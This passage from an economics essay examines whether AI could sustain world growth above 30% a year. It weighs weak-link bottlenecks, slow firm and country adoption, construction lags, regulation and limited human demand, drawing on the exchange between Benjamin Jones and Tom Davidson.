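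But a large reward doesn't guarantee quick success. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since the US military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles, though the reward was obvious from the start. He also cites radiology, where reading scans is only one part of the job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more.

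Coey also suggests that the model include "digital workers", whose numbers grow with investment. Adding them would help only if they could do the tasks that hold output back. If the bottleneck were rewiring houses, for example, more programmers wouldn't help. He also suggests that AI could make people more productive at tasks it can't fully automate. If AI helps a nurse care for 50% more patients, *H* rises by 50% in that task, and if it did the same for every human task, the ceiling on output would also rise by 50%. He grants that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

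Some optimists go further and expect robots to match a typical worker at most physical tasks by around 2030. The elasticity between human and automated tasks would then hardly matter, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than people. These optimists can fairly object that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to reveal such a break, since the figures for individual industries mostly stop in 2017 and those for private business in 2023. Historical data can't show what a machine that learns almost any task would do, or that such a machine is close. Factory robots also still face the cost and reliability limits described earlier.

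A break with the past is easier to see in computer work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for its newest model. The share of projects that AI couldn't do therefore fell by 40% in about a year. In Jones and Tonetti's history, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. This comparison favors AI because the index contains no physical work and measures what AI can do, while the historical figure is meant to measure what firms actually automated.

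Software, where AI has gone furthest, already shows signs of weak links. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives that result if coding accounts for about 36% of the work behind a release. Unlimited code would then raise releases by at most 56%, unless AI also took over testing, reviewing and deciding what to build. Downloads didn't rise to match, so some of the new software may have lacked users.

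## Could slow adoption, regulation or limited demand keep growth below 30%?

Code adds almost nothing to output until a firm turns it into something people use. In his 2024 reading list, Tadepalli makes this point more generally, drawing on a model by the economists Tor Jakob Klette and Samuel Kortum. Unlike most growth models, theirs includes firms, and AI can raise growth only through the products those firms sell. If workers resist AI tools or cling to old habits, AI will therefore have a smaller effect on growth, though Tadepalli doesn't say how much smaller.

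### Slow firms can lose their customers

In Klette and Kortum's model, the set of goods is fixed, and the firm with the best version of a good sells it to the whole market. Firms spend money on research. When a firm's research succeeds, it improves one good, usually one that another firm sells, and takes over that market. A firm grows by winning goods faster than it loses them, and it closes when it loses its last one. New firms enter by improving a good that an existing firm sells.

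Growth in the model is *g* = μ · ln *q*, where μ is the number of improvements per good per year and *q* is the factor by which each one raises quality. If each improvement makes a good 10% better, 2% growth requires one about every five years. Growth of 30% requires nearly three a year, so a new firm would take over the typical product every four or five months.

The model can also be used to answer Tadepalli's worry. Suppose existing firms refuse to use AI, while new firms, which used to make a quarter of all improvements, use it to make ten times as many as before. Growth still rises from 2% to about 6.6%. Newcomers would also take over the average product in about two years, so the old firms' refusal would delay faster growth by a few years at most. The model exaggerates the speed, since real customers have contracts and habits and don't all switch as soon as a better product appears.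 But if AI-based newcomers had 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would still pass half of it in the sixth year.

Existing firms do seem slow to adopt AI. Carollo and colleagues found that most US firms use it lightly or not at all. One reason may be that adoption hurts performance at first. McElheran et al. (2025) studied US manufacturers between 2017 and 2021 and found that AI worsened their performance on average in the short run, before growth picked up. In a later version, McElheran (2026) reports that young firms fared better than older ones, particularly startups that aimed to grow. This supports the idea that newcomers can get around slow incumbents. But the stronger growth appears among firms that survived the initial losses, so it overstates what a typical adopter can expect. The data also end before ChatGPT's release.

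Newcomers can't do much where competition is weak. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* argues that a large part of GDP comes from government and subsidised sectors that won't adopt AI quickly or use it well. For example, a public university that ignores AI may keep its funding and students for decades, and the Baumol effect would make such institutions a growing share of the economy.

Whole countries can also be slow to automate. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models poor countries as following the same path of automation as rich ones, but years later. The accompanying post, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. If machines are ten times less competitive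 with workers in one country than in another, and their cost halves every three years, the first country lags the second by about ten years.

After 25 years, the lag would leave people in poor countries with about a fifth of the average income they would otherwise have had. But the lag would do little to keep world growth below 30%. Low- and middle-income countries outside China produce a bit under a fifth of world output, so if they grew at 5%, the rest of the world would need to grow at about 36% for world growth to reach 30%. The drag would also fade, because countries that fall behind make up a shrinking share of world output, unlike essential industries that fall behind, whose share grows.

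### Replacing the machines, and the people who own them

New firms still need equipment. In his review of Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Benjamin Jones argued that each doubling of productivity would almost surely require new capital equipment. The move from horses to airplanes left few stables or coach drivers and required airports, supply chains and new skills. After 25 years of 30% growth, people would be roughly a thousand times richer, so airports and pilots could become obsolete within a single career. Jones expects the owners of old equipment and people with old skills to resist. He also points out that most people live in countries that don't fully use existing technology.

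Davidson replied that a lot of growth wouldn't need new kinds of infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average. If everyone reached that level in 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year. AI could also provide medical advice, legal work and tutoring through existing devices, or guide a plumber through a difficult repair.

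The example of rich consumers avoids one of Jones's objections because it requires no new inventions, but the need to build vastly more houses, cars and aircraft is another problem. Jones also answered that the example shifts the discussion from advancing the technological frontier to helping poor countries catch up. Corruption, conflict and weak property rights hold those countries back, and he saw no argument for how AI would fix them.

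They also disagreed about how much services alone could grow the economy. Jones calculated that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, calculated that it would quadruple income. The usual formula gives Jones's 50% when the elasticity is about 0.37. At 30% annual growth, income would reach Jones's limit in a year and a half and Davidson's in a little over five years.

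Jones and Davidson ended up closer than they started. Jones still found sustained 30% growth very extreme, but said a limited period of it, such as a decade, seemed more plausible. Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts.

Neither of them worked out how construction time affects growth. Suppose an economy could grow by 30% a year if new capital started producing immediately. If new capital instead takes *L* years to start producing, the growth rate solves *g* = *r* · e^(−*gL*), where *r* is the growth rate without the wait and both rates are continuously compounded. A one-year wait cuts annual growth from 30% to 24%, a two-year wait to 20% and a four-year wait to 16%. The wait both delays the boom and lowers growth for as long as machines build machines, because each generation of factories is late to start building the next. This limit doesn't apply to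 software and other things that don't need new factories.

### Whether rules could hold

Regulation can lengthen that wait. If a power station takes two years to build, getting the permits may take even longer, and a drug that AI designs in an afternoon still needs clinical trials. Governments could also restrict AI itself by limiting the training of new models, requiring licences to release them or keeping certain jobs for people. Jones expects doctors and lawyers who stand to lose their work to push for such rules, and he doubts governments would soon replace most of their own unionised staff.

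Davidson suggested that AI could do most of the work in regulated professions while a qualified person gives legal approval. Jones replied that the person then becomes the bottleneck. Both can be right. If a doctor needs five minutes to check and sign what used to take half an hour, each doctor can handle six times as many cases, but the doctor's time still limits the total.

Strict rules in one industry also leave room for growth elsewhere. If rules froze output in a fifth of the economy, slightly more than healthcare's share in the US, while output everywhere else became unlimited, total output could still rise fivefold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. That is enough for six years of 30% growth. Rules on construction or energy could limit growth more, because every other industry needs buildings and power.

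Erdil and Besiroglu reply that regulation would have to hold for a long time, and in many countries at once, despite enormous incentives for countries to abandon it. Davidson similarly thinks that if one region let AI and robots automate its economy, others would probably follow, or that region would eventually dominate world output. This could still take a while. If a region with 5% of world output grew at 40% a year and the rest of the world at 3%, world growth would pass 30% after about 13 years, when the region produced nearly three quarters of world output.

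The argument is weaker if the region can't get what it needs to grow. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment to produce them, so a few governments could deny both to everyone else. Countries have kept some restrictions for decades, such as bans on cloning people, but a government that allowed cloning wouldn't have gained much of an economic advantage over its neighbours. If countries enforce strict limits on AI together, they can prevent explosive growth for as long as they keep cooperating. Otherwise, regulation is more likely to delay explosive growth, or to lower its peak by making everything slower to build. Erdil and Besiroglu list the strength of the regulatory response among the main open questions.

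### What people would do with the money

Another economist who reviewed Davidson's report put the chance of explosive growth in world output at about 0%, even if AI could replace people in every task. The same reviewer put the chance of explosive productivity growth at about 20%. The reviewer is probably Dietrich Vollrath, whom Davidson thanks for comments in a summary published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The two estimates differ because of what people might do once they are rich.

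People might work less as they got richer, and output might then not rise at all. If productivity grew by 30% a year and a third of that reached wages, living standards would double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would be four times as well off at 35, and could retire or take every other year off to travel.

Davidson answered that people can stop working without reducing output if machines do the work. The reviewer accepted this in principle, but thought people might also stop accumulating machines, and asked how many robot servants one family can use. Leisure therefore matters most if people still do the tasks that limit total output. In that case, cutting the working week from 40 hours to 15 would lower the ceiling on output by more than 60%. The past suggests a milder effect. Annual working hours in rich countries have fallen by roughly half since 1870, while output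 per person has risen more than tenfold.

People might also want some things only from other people. Coey (2025) quotes Baumol's remark that mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, which greatly raised productivity. But Coey grants that if customers insist on a human, no machine can be a perfect substitute. Latham-Proença's post mentions yoga teachers and sports as examples. The reviewer expects businesses to sell more goods that appeal to buyers because they are made inefficiently, like a suit made from yarn that Peruvian villagers spun by hand.

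Better AI wouldn't remove this limit, which depends on how much people care that a human made the product or provided the service. If human-made goods and services account for 5% of spending and their output stays fixed, total output can rise at most 20-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. That allows more than 11 years of 30% growth. A larger share would lower the limit, but people who lose other jobs could raise it by moving into this kind of work, for example as yoga teachers.

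A shortage of new wants is harder to measure. Jeff Bezos has about 60,000 times the reviewer's wealth, by the reviewer's estimate, but not 60,000 times as many refrigerators. As refrigerators get cheaper, people spend the savings on holidays, surgery and classes, which leads to the Baumol effect. New products can interrupt this effect by giving people something else to buy.

Davidson pointed out that average income worldwide was only about a sixth of the US average. Bringing everyone up to that level would take almost seven years of 30% growth, and few of them would have run out of things to want. The reviewer called this a good counterargument and agreed that people might always want better health, which could justify building huge numbers of robots and AI systems for medical research. Limited demand would eventually slow productivity growth, but the reviewer didn't know whether that would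 happen at twice today's level or a thousand times it. A hundredfold increase would leave room for more than 17 years of explosive growth.

World output also includes new factories, laboratories and weapons, which can keep increasing after households have all the refrigerators they want. In the exchange with Jones, Davidson distinguished growth in what people consume from growth that also includes what AI systems and robots use. He thought the second kind could plausibly stay at 30% for longer. The economy could then pass the threshold for explosive growth while ordinary people's lives improved much more slowly.
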